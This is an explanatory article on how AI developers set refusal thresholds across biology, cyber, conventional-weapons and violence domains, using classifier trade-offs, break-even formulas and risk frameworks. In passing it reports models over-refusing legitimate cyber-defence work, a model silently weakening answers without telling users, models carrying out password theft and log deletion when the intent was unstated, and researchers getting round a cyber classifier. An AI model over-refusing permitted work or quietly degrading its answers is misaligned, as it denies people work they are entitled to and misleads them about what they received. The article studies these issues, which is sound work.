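# Consistency of risk thresholds across harm domains in AI refusal policies

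## How AI companies decide what a model refuses

A refusal policy is the combination of written rules, training and filters that determines which requests an AI model declines. The large AI companies all have refusal policies that are much stricter about some subjects than others. For example, if a graduate student asks Claude Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic sells to the general public, to help plan a virology experiment, the student will probably see a notice that a less capable model has taken over the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated checks reroute "a large fraction" of biology questions whose answers have both peaceful and harmful uses, as well as requests for hacking tools and a narrow set of requests about building AI systems. Firearms are not on that list. If the same student asks how a semi-automatic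 rifle reloads, the stronger model will most likely answer.

Guns kill people every day, while biological attacks are very rare. But a rifle cannot start an epidemic, and information about rifles is available in any library. Companies that treat requests about guns and bioweapons differently might therefore be applying one standard of risk to two very different dangers. The difference might also come from politicians' attention to bioweapons or a company's worries about lawsuits. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of what happens to a request after a user sends it.

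### The layers of a refusal policy

The outermost layer is the usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans designing weapons, breaking into computers without permission and facilitating violence, among other things. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. Anthropic writes these rules itself, though it may agree different ones with government customers. Whether a use is allowed depends on its purpose and on permission, so a security researcher may attack a system with the owner's authorisation, but the same attack is banned without it. The written policy provides no way to verify that the researcher has that authorisation.

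Unlike a usage policy, which is about users, a published behaviour document is about the model. A prominent example is the *Model Spec* (2025) of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Apart from an overview, it consists of direct instructions to the model. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or outside developer can switch off, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies to a request for help making a bomb. Only a default against abuse applies when a user wants the model to mock them for fun, and the user's wish generally overrides it. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, an announcement from February 2025, OpenAI said it intended one section, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason for a refusal. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October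 2026 but kept its own firm boundaries.

OpenAI points out that the model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. Better drafting of a refusal policy won't solve this problem, so a rule about a type of question has to cover everyone who might ask it.

Neither document affects the model until the company trains the model to follow it. In refusal training, developers give the model many requests, score its responses against the written rules and adjust it to make the preferred responses more likely. A trained model can use the whole conversation, including tone, earlier questions and any reason the user gives, so it can often distinguish a novelist's murder scene from a plan to kill a neighbour, although it cannot distinguish an honest novelist from somebody pretending to be one. OpenAI adds that training never covers every situation, and that a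 model may learn to give the right responses for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations.

Training can also make a model too permissive. Mythos 5.1 is a Claude model with looser safeguards for vetted users. In tests for its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The model also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, which suggests that the virology student's trouble comes mostly from the next layer, the safety classifiers.

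Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during a conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write a rulebook that separates allowed from restricted content, ask experts inside and outside the company for comments, generate training data from the rulebook and train the classifier on that data. The classifier can recognise a subject and a type of task. It checks everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger it.

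A classifier has much more trouble identifying who is asking. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign, where "dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, counts as high-risk dual use because clients pay penetration testers to do it to find holes. Anthropic accepts that the difference between the tester and the criminal is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Until it can better restrict access to people it trusts, it aims to block both on Fable 5.

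Account enforcement is slower than checking single messages, but it can detect a harmful plan spread across questions that each look harmless. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of the products and may warn a user or limit, suspend or close the account. Finding patterns across messages requires records. When Fable 5 launched, every user had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Enforcement cannot take back an answer that a user has already received. Under Anthropic's policy, a block is not by itself a sign of a violation.

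Trusted access, the last layer, does consider who is asking. Anthropic sells one model under two names, as it explains in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable 5.1 is for everybody, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, is for cybersecurity and life-science professionals the company has vetted. Anthropic developed the life-science programme with the US government. Vetting can distinguish a working virologist from an anonymous user, but it cannot rule out that the virologist has bad intentions, and it probably does little to help students or hobbyists without institutional backing.

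### The four harm domains

A harm domain is a class of misuse with its own rules. The biology and chemistry domain covers help with making or spreading pathogens, toxins and poisonous chemicals. The cyber domain covers breaking into computers, spying on them or damaging them. The conventional weapons domain covers firearms, ammunition and explosives. The violence domain covers threatening, planning or encouraging physical harm to people, whatever the method.

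| Harm domain | Clearly harmless request | Ambiguous request | Clearly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | How a vaccine trains the immune system | Help with growing a dangerous virus in a laboratory | Help with making a virus spread more easily, in order to infect people |
| Cyber | Fixing a known flaw in one's own program | Writing an exploit for a system that the user claims to have permission to test | Writing ransomware to extort a company |
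| Conventional weapons | How to store a hunting rifle safely | Which body armour stops which ammunition | How to buy a gun without the licence that the law requires |
| Violence | Why a historical massacre happened | Finding a named person's home address, with no reason given | Planning an assault on a co-worker |

Any sensible policy answers harmless requests and refuses clearly harmful ones, so a policy's strictness depends on how it treats ambiguous ones, which are common in biology. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

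The boundaries between the domains are unclear. Anthropic's usage policy groups all weapons under one heading and lists improvised explosives on the same line as nuclear and biological arms. A question about a shooting may fall under conventional weapons or violence, depending on whether it concerns the gun or the victim.

### False positives and false negatives

A classifier can block a request it should have allowed (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative).

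In effect, the classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the company chooses the score at which blocking begins. The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap, partly because capable attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. Lowering the cut-off blocks more attackers but also more legitimate users, such as students. To block more attackers and fewer legitimate users at the same time, the company needs a classifier that separates the two groups better.

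Anthropic has chosen a low cut-off for blocking requests to its strongest public models. It deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls the "safety margin", so that it misses fewer harmful ones (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Later that month, it retrained a cyber classifier after researchers at Amazon found a way around it. The new version stops their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often.

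In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in finer detail, and biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. The company also checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no matching figure for misses. It is therefore hard to say how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more permissive one.

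Because malicious requests are rare, catching a few more of them can mean wrongly blocking many more harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 people each send one request on a sensitive subject, and 10 of them mean harm. The table compares two settings of an imaginary classifier. The looser setting catches 7 of the 10 malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The stricter setting catches 9 and wrongly blocks 5%.

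| Setting | Malicious, blocked | Malicious, answered | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, answered | Innocent share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 | 3 | 100 | 9,890 | 93% |
| Stricter | 9 | 1 | 500 | 9,490 | 98% |

Under either setting, almost everyone the classifier blocks is innocent, because harmless requests far outnumber malicious ones. Even if it caught all 10 malicious requests, 91% of the blocked users would be innocent, because it would still block 100 harmless requests. In general, the innocent share of those blocked is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*], where *p* is the malicious share of requests, *t* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. If one request in ten were malicious instead of one in a thousand, only 11% of the users blocked under the looser setting would be innocent.

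The stricter setting stops two more malicious requests than the looser one but also blocks 400 more harmless ones. Whether frustrating 200 people to stop one malicious request is justified depends on what the attacker would have done with the answer, and on the break-even share, the proportion of malicious askers at which answering does as much harm as good. The table also overstates how well the classifier works, since a real attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again.

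The table sorts people by intent, but Anthropic builds its classifiers around subject matter and defines a false positive as a block on content outside the restricted subjects. Virology research falls within those subjects, so blocking an honest virologist counts as a correct detection. This explains how Anthropic can list biology among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates and, on the same help page, recommend against using Fable for professional biology research. Published false-positive rates can therefore be low even if the classifiers block many innocent people.

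### Refusals, fallbacks and partial answers

A refusal leaves the user with no answer. A fallback sends the request to a less capable model, which answers unless its own safeguards also block it. In a partial answer, the original model responds but leaves something out. For example, it might explain what a poison does to the body but not how to make it.

The same block can look different to different customers. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request can fall back to a weaker model. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays with that model until the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get a refusal everywhere.

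A test that measures strictness by counting only refusals will score a fallback to a weaker model as an ordinary answer. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded fallbacks in a separate log, and testers who did not search that log could mistake the weaker model's answers for Fable's.

Partial answers are even harder to detect. When it launched in June 2026, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling users. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, and Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours. Anthropic now lists these requests among those that trigger a visible fallback. Users who don't know that an answer has been weakened may rely on it, whereas after an open refusal they can rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

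### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework governs whether a company releases a model and with what safeguards. The company makes this decision before customers can send the model individual requests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra protection.

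Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The threshold depends on what the model can do, not on who is using it or what they ask.

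A company's risk framework affects what its model refuses through the choice of safeguards. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and found it short of the next risk tier for chemical and biological weapons, it kept the restrictions on research biology that it had applied to the previous version. Those restrictions determine what happens to an individual scientist's question. A framework does not lead to a dedicated classifier for a danger it leaves out, although the company may still build one for other reasons. In METR's comparison, the most common threats are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and none of the twelve companies names firearms or ordinary interpersonal violence.

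## What a consistent threshold would be

Different thresholds can follow from one rule. For example, a road authority may set a 30 km/h limit outside a school and a 120 km/h limit on a motorway. Both limits can be based on the same value for a life and the same value for a minute of driving time, because a fast car is more likely to kill somebody outside a school.

Whether an AI company is consistent depends on what it should hold constant across harm domains. It could use the same wording in every domain, refuse the same share of requests, add safeguards at the same level of model ability, or give up the same amount of benefit for each unit of harm prevented. These aims conflict, so a company that achieves one usually has to give up the others.

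### Four senses of consistency

Identical wording is the easiest kind of consistency to check. Google DeepMind's frontier safety framework comes close to it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the framework's thresholds for cyberattacks and for CBRN weapons, and both depend on whether a model causes "additional expected harm at severe scale". A refusal policy could also use one sentence for every domain, such as "do not help with a central step of an attack", but that sentence would cover much more ordinary work in some domains than in others. Growing a virus is a central step in a biological attack, but also in making a live vaccine. Loading a rifle is a central step in a shooting, and any hunting manual explains it. A company that applied the sentence literally would refuse to explain how to load a rifle, which would protect almost nobody. If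 it made an exception for rifles, it would be applying different thresholds under the same wording.

Equal refusal rates are also easy to measure, but they don't reflect who is asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which every request was legitimate. The three models in the study refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. None of these refusals stopped an attacker, but the same 12.2% rate would be far too low in a group where half the askers were criminals.

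Equal refusal rates would not be fair even if the classifier caught every attacker. Suppose 10,000 people ask ambiguous questions about cyber and 10,000 others ask them about biology, with 100 attackers in the cyber group and one in the biology group. The company refuses the 500 most suspicious requests in each group and catches all 101 attackers. In cyber, it turns away four honest people for each attacker. In biology, it turns away 499 honest people to stop one attacker, and whether that is justified depends on what the attacker would have done.

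A company could instead add safeguards in every domain once its model matches, say, an expert with ten years' experience, but expert knowledge is more dangerous in some domains than in others. An AI agent with expert hacking skills can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, since the whole attack takes place on computers. A model with expert knowledge of virology still needs somebody to do the laboratory work, as Anterola and colleagues point out. A model with an experienced gunsmith's knowledge adds little to the danger from guns already on sale.

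A company's exchange rate is consistent if, in every domain, it gives up the same amount of benefit to honest users for each unit of expected harm it prevents. Its wording, refusal rates and capability thresholds can still differ between domains. Some domains can also be stricter than others under equal wording or equal capability levels, but only by accident. An equal exchange rate gives a reason for the difference, and that reason can turn out to be wrong.

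### The break-even share

An equal exchange rate leads to a simple rule for each type of request. Let *m* be the share of askers who are malicious, and let *u* be how much an answer raises a malicious asker's chance of success, compared with the other means available. Let *S* be the severity of a successful attack, in dollars, and let *B* be the benefit of the answer to an honest asker.

If the company answers one request of this type, picked at random, there is a chance *m* that the asker is malicious, in which case the answer does expected harm of *u*·*S*. There is a chance 1 − *m* that the asker is honest and gains *B*. The company should therefore refuse when

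*m*·*u*·*S* > (1 − *m*)·*B*.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for *m* gives the break-even share:

*m*\* = *B* / (*u*·*S* + *B*).

Refusing does more good than answering only when the share of malicious askers is above this break-even share. When *u*·*S* is much larger than *B*, the break-even share is roughly *B* divided by *u*·*S*, so it is about ten times smaller for an attack ten times as severe.

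The numbers in the next table illustrate how the rule behaves and are not estimates of real dangers. *B* is $10 in every row.

| Harm domain | Added chance of success (*u*) | Severity (*S*) | Expected harm per malicious asker (*u*·*S*) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.01 | $100,000 | $1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Violence | 0.001 | $10 million | $10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Conventional weapons | 0.01 | $50 million | $500,000 | About 1 in 50,000 |
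| Biology | 0.0001 | $100 billion | $10 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| Biology, lower uplift | 0.0000001 | $100 billion | $10,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Under the assumptions in the first four rows, a company could apply the same principle to cyber and biology and still tolerate a share of malicious askers 10,000 times higher in cyber. The fifth row keeps the $100 billion catastrophe but cuts the uplift from one in ten thousand to one in ten million. The break-even share for biology is then the same as for violence, which removes the argument for treating biology more strictly. Justifying a strict threshold therefore requires some belief about how much the model's answer helps to cause an epidemic, as well as how large the epidemic could be.

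The benefit matters just as much. If an honest biologist gains $10,000 from an answer instead of $10, the break-even share in the original biology row also rises to about 1 in 1,000. If attackers can find the same information elsewhere, *u* is zero and the break-even share is 100%, because refusing protects nobody, however bad the attack would be.

The company has to compare the break-even share with the real proportion of malicious askers, which depends partly on how often people attempt each kind of harm, so a low break-even share isn't enough reason to refuse. If only one in ten million biology askers were malicious, the company should answer even under the original biology assumptions. If one in a thousand askers were malicious in every domain, it should answer the cyber requests and refuse those about conventional weapons and biology, while answering and refusing would be about equally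 good for violence.

The same arithmetic helps choose a classifier's cut-off. In the example of the two classifier settings, the stricter one wrongly blocked 200 more harmless requests for each extra malicious request it stopped. At $10 per harmless request blocked, that costs $2,000, which would be worth paying to prevent the $10,000 of expected harm in the violence row, but not the $1,000 in the cyber row.

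Now suppose a company sends blocked requests to a weaker fallback model, which gives honest users an answer worth $8 and gives attackers nothing useful. Each wrongly blocked user then loses $2 instead of $10, and the break-even share for cyber falls from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 500. A company that reroutes requests can therefore justify a wider safety margin than one that refuses them outright.

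### Thresholds in units of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for setting AI thresholds in units of risk. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold limits how likely and how large a harm may be. A company that measures cyber and CBRN risks in the same units can direct its safety effort to where it reduces risk the most. With separate capability thresholds, it cannot tell whether it is spending heavily on the smaller risk.

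Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit without a threshold, by estimating its risks and acting on the estimates. A threshold adds a commitment, because the company sets the limit before it estimates how much risk a particular model adds. This makes it harder to set the limit just above the risk of a model it wants to sell. But because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and would base most release decisions on the capability thresholds.

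Anterola and colleagues, who published their paper in July 2026, try to carry this out. They want a common minimum that outsiders could check across companies. For both cyber and biology, they define the expected harm of each type of attack as

*N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from a success. They calculate this with and without AI and add up the differences. The result is a total for society, whereas the break-even rule concerns a single request, but both multiply an added chance of success by a severity.

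For cyber, they start from an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026 that Anthropic has since surpassed, would increase the number of attempts by 20%, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, causing $19.2 billion of extra harm.

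The extra harm across all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a reference level of $1 billion, which they take from the definition of a catastrophe in California's AI law. A company would have to cut attackers' exposure to the model to about 1.5% of what public access gives them to get below that level.

| Who can use the model | Extra cyber harm per year |
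|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| Company staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

The conclusion about public access holds even if the baseline contains large errors. If cybercrime cost only $100 billion without AI, the extra harm would still be $13.6 billion. The conclusion about vetting is much weaker, because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting cuts the exposure from the least skilled attackers to a thousandth of its public level, and they acknowledge that they have no measurements to support this figure. The paper therefore sets a target for vetting without showing that any existing programme meets it. The $1 billion threshold is also hard to compare with the $67.9 billion figure, because the California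 law applies the threshold to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, most of it from small crimes.

The cyber calculation is of limited use for judging consistency because it leaves out benefits. Anterola and colleagues set the value of AI to defenders at zero and don't count what other users gain. They also test a case in which better defences cancel 75% of the harm from the most common crimes, and the total is still $30.7 billion. But a fixed ceiling on harm doesn't set how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit, so it would treat a model that saves the world $100 billion a year the same as one that saves nothing.

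The paper's proposed capability threshold also doesn't follow from its dollar figures. A model would cross the threshold by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at least once, with enough trials to be confident that the true success rate is above zero. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. But by the paper's arithmetic, a model that never completes the attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly 50 times the reference level. Although the threshold marks a real change in what models can do, a company that took the expected harm at face value would have put safeguards on much weaker models.

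For biology, Anterola and colleagues keep the formula but give no numbers for *N* or *h*. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, all of which have to succeed. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and the other five stages together succeed 1% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds 0.5% of the time. If AI made planning perfect, the attack would still fail 99 times out of 100. The success rate stays this low only if laboratory work stays difficult, and Anterola and colleagues cite evidence that AI and automation are making it easier.

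In cyber, researchers can check their estimates against records of real break-ins. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check against, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that they can't set a biology threshold yet. The threshold they describe would rely on a simulation using experts' estimates, which nobody has collected. It would be met if the attackers' chance of success rose by a set ratio, such as a doubling, in at least one in ten simulated scenarios. The increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as acquiring and preparing the material.

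Even this future threshold would only partly measure expected harm. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance, but the ratio is the same. Cyber and biology would therefore share a formula but not yet a threshold. The paper doesn't cover conventional weapons or ordinary violence. For its third subject, the automation of AI research, it uses the speed of AI progress instead of expected harm.

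### The same weighing inside cybersecurity

An equal exchange rate should also hold within a domain. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing attack risk against defensive value for each cyber request. Experts rate the request on five properties, most of which correspond to a term in the break-even formula:

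- **Offensive Action Contribution**, the share of an attack that the answer would complete, and **Technical Complexity**, the skill that the answer supplies. Together they do the work of *u*.
- **Offensive Risk**, which covers how much harm the attack could do, how far it could spread and how easily victims could recover. It is close to *S*.
- **Defensive Benefit**, which is close to *B*.
- **Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users**, which says something about *m*, since a request that honest people almost never make is more suspicious.

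A request to check a private program for security flaws scores low on Offensive Action Contribution. The score rises if the user also wants code to exploit the flaws, and it is highest if the user wants the model to find and attack targets on the internet. A rule against "hacking" would cover all of these requests or none.

Linder and colleagues also compare two requests for a script that starts automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, puts both under the same technique. The experts rated the Windows request as low-risk, fairly easy and common among legitimate users, and the Cisco request as riskier, harder and less common. Answering one and refusing the other could follow from a single rule, even though it would look inconsistent to somebody who only had the catalogue.

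The ratings exclude what users say about their purpose, because attackers lie. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to take the same actions, which included collecting passwords from cloud storage and deleting the activity logs. All three models refused one request because its introduction announced a theft, and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency. Under the break-even rule, the criticism is narrower. Somebody who announces a theft is almost certainly malicious, so nothing is lost by refusing. The models were wrong to carry out the other request if its content was dangerous enough to refuse from an anonymous user.

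Under the framework, organisations choose their own exchange rate. The strictest example policy allows only requests with low Offensive Risk and at least moderate Defensive Benefit. The framework also has no rating for how often criminals make a request, and without one a company can't calculate *m*. Linder and colleagues list such a rating as a possible addition. An attacker can still split a dangerous task into small requests that each score low.

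### Many deaths at once

The break-even rule treats one attack that kills 1,000 people as exactly as bad as 1,000 attacks that kill one person each. Many people disagree, and so do some safety regulators. *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive for sites that store dangerous chemicals, says decisions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". If these regulators are right, biology might need a stricter threshold than its expected harm implies.

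Engineers often judge such risks with frequency-fatality curves, or FN-curves. To draw one, an analyst lists the accidents that could happen at a site, with the number of deaths and the yearly frequency of each (Evans and Høj, 2023, *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*). For every number *N*, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that would kill *N* or more people, and plots the total against *N* on logarithmic scales. A regulator draws a limit line on the chart, and a site fails if its curve rises above the line. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, the regulator has to choose the frequency at which the line starts, its slope and any cut-offs. With a slope of −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and with a slope of −2, they must be a hundred times rarer. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch rule with a slope of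 −2.

HSE's best-known limit is a single point on such a chart. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames whose risk ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so an AI company can't simply borrow the number. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* also states that current policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning those that matter only because many people could die together.

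Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. For example, a line with a slope of −1 through HSE's point would allow accidents killing *N* or more people at most once in 100 × *N* years. A hypothetical site with a single possible accident, which would kill 50 people once in 4,000 years, would fail because the line allows this only once in 5,000 years. A second site whose curve runs exactly along the line, from one death to 1,000, would pass, although it would kill about six times as many people in an average year.

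Two designs can also each be over the line when a coin toss between them is within it. Suppose one design would kill 10 people once in 700 years, and the other would kill 1,000 people once in 70,000 years. Both exceed the limit. If the regulator tossed a fair coin to choose between them, each accident would become half as likely, and the combined risk would be within the limit.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. A regulator could still give disasters extra weight under this approach, by counting 1,000 deaths at once as worse than 1,000 separate deaths before taking the average. Whether it should is disputed. Momal, in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, surveyed a panel of nuclear safety professionals, whose answers tended to support extra weight for severe accidents. This shows what these professionals believe, but they may be wrong. Adler, Hammitt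 and Treich (2012) compare several ways of valuing reductions in the risk of death, including standard cost-benefit analysis, and examine the conditions under which each is averse to catastrophes. Whether disasters should get extra weight depends on the moral theory as well as the facts about accidents.

In the break-even formula, aversion to disasters raises *S*. If a company counts the $100 billion biological attack as ten times worse than its cost, the break-even share falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. A squared penalty lowers the share much further. The biological attack in the table is 10,000 times as severe as the violent one, so squaring would multiply its weight by another 10,000 and lower the break-even share to 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so the company would have to refuse everyone if it thought that even one person on Earth might misuse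 the answer.

A company can give disasters modest extra weight and remain consistent if it applies the same weight in every domain. A cyberattack that killed thousands of people by cutting the power to hospitals would have to count as much as an epidemic that killed the same number.

### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows the real value of *u* for a biological attack, and the result of the worked example depends heavily on it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe may give only a very broad range, with no clear place to draw a line. A company could pick whichever value in that range justifies its existing policy.

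However, Raman and colleagues also observe that capability thresholds still contain a tolerance for risk, though a less visible one. Working backwards from a refusal with the break-even formula can reveal it. Suppose a company refuses a type of biology question even though it thinks only 1 asker in 100,000 is malicious. With the table's values for *S* and *B*, refusing makes sense only if an answer raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 1 in 100,000. Experts can debate whether that increase is plausible, and they can ask the company to make the same calculation for questions about guns.

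Uncertainty also favours some caution, even without a special rule. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that the uplift is the higher biology value in the table and a 90% chance that it is the lower one. The average is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the lower value, and the break-even share is also about 1 in 100,000. Planning only for the most likely value would therefore be a mistake.

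HSE goes further and accepts that a regulator facing great uncertainty might have to focus more on a hazard's consequences than on its likelihood. Raman and colleagues also recommend margins of safety. Both positions are reasonable, but an extra margin on top of the average needs its own justification, because the average already includes the worst case. A company that adds a margin for biology also has to consider how uncertain its estimates are in other domains. Estimates for cyber draw on records of real attacks, so a smaller margin there would be consistent.

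### Irreversible harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where harm is irreversible. A company can later loosen a threshold that proves too strict, but it can't take back an answer or a virus that has begun to spread. A formula that compares only today's harms and benefits leaves out the value of waiting when better evidence is on the way.

This is a good argument for starting strict with a new model and loosening later, but a weaker one for treating biology differently from violence, because a murder is as irreversible for the victim as a death in an epidemic. An epidemic differs in that it can keep growing after the attacker has stopped, and perhaps do damage from which a society never recovers. Both differences belong in *S*. Linder and colleagues take this approach in cyber, where ease of recovery is one of the factors that determine Offensive Risk.

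Refusals can do permanent damage too. If a hospital's security staff are refused help while criminals are encrypting its records, a looser threshold next month won't help them. A company that gives extra weight to irreversible harm from its answers should give the same weight to irreversible harm from its refusals.

### Help that is wrong whatever the odds

Some people believe that helping to make a weapon of mass destruction is wrong in itself, and that no amount of help to vaccine researchers could make up for it. HSE acknowledges that some people similarly regard certain industrial hazards as morally unacceptable, and that weighing costs against benefits tends to ignore other ethical considerations.

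When the asker's purpose is obvious, the two views nearly always agree. If *m* is 1, there is no honest asker to lose a benefit, so under the break-even rule the company should refuse in every domain, even if the expected harm is tiny. The views differ when the answer makes no difference to the attacker. If a man says he wants to shoot his wife and asks how to load the gun, refusing and answering are equally good under the rule, because he could find out in a minute elsewhere. Most people would say that the model should still refuse. A company can add a principle of refusing in such cases, and honest users would lose almost nothing.

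Ambiguous requests are harder for the absolute view. Almost any useful fact about pathogens could help somebody with bad intentions, so a ban that applied however unlikely the harm would cover a large part of medicine. HSE reports a related criticism that limits applied whatever the benefits can push regulators into decisions about worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality.

HSE's framework combines the two approaches. For members of the public, HSE treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below that level, it weighs the cost of further safety measures against the risk they would remove, and it regards a yearly chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An AI company could likewise ban a short list of requests outright and use the break-even share for the rest.

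To be consistent, a company would have to base a ban on a feature of the harm, such as the potential to kill thousands of people, rather than on the name of the domain. Otherwise it would violate the moral requirement to treat like cases alike. A ban on help with mass killing would cover some attacks on dams and power grids, but not every question about a poison that could kill only one person.

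## How strictly developers treat biology, cyber, weapons and violence

OpenAI puts violence and biological weapons in the same sentence of its highest-level rules. These rules are a short list of red lines at the start of the Model Spec, and they apply to every OpenAI model in every product. Under one of them, nobody should ever use the models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms". OpenAI's examples include acts of violence, terrorism, and the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 reorganisation, which grouped the guidance under five values, including minimising harm. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged.

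OpenAI's red line depends mainly on how severe the harm is, as a consistent ban requires. But its examples of violence are genocide, war crimes, torture and similar atrocities, so it is unclear whether a plan to beat up a neighbour would count. The red line does not mention firearms, so answering a question about guns would cross it only if the answer amounted to help with serious violence or terrorism.

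### Where the written rules diverge

OpenAI's more detailed rule, on what it calls information hazards, is stricter about biology. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec bars the model from giving "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illicit or could harm people or property, but for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons it bars "any steps". Read literally, the rule forbids even a rough outline of how to make a nerve agent but may allow one for a pipe bomb.

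Under the rule, the model can still answer questions about dangerous subjects. If information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic advice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether US law regulates the Ebola virus as a dangerous pathogen, and the model should simply answer that it does.

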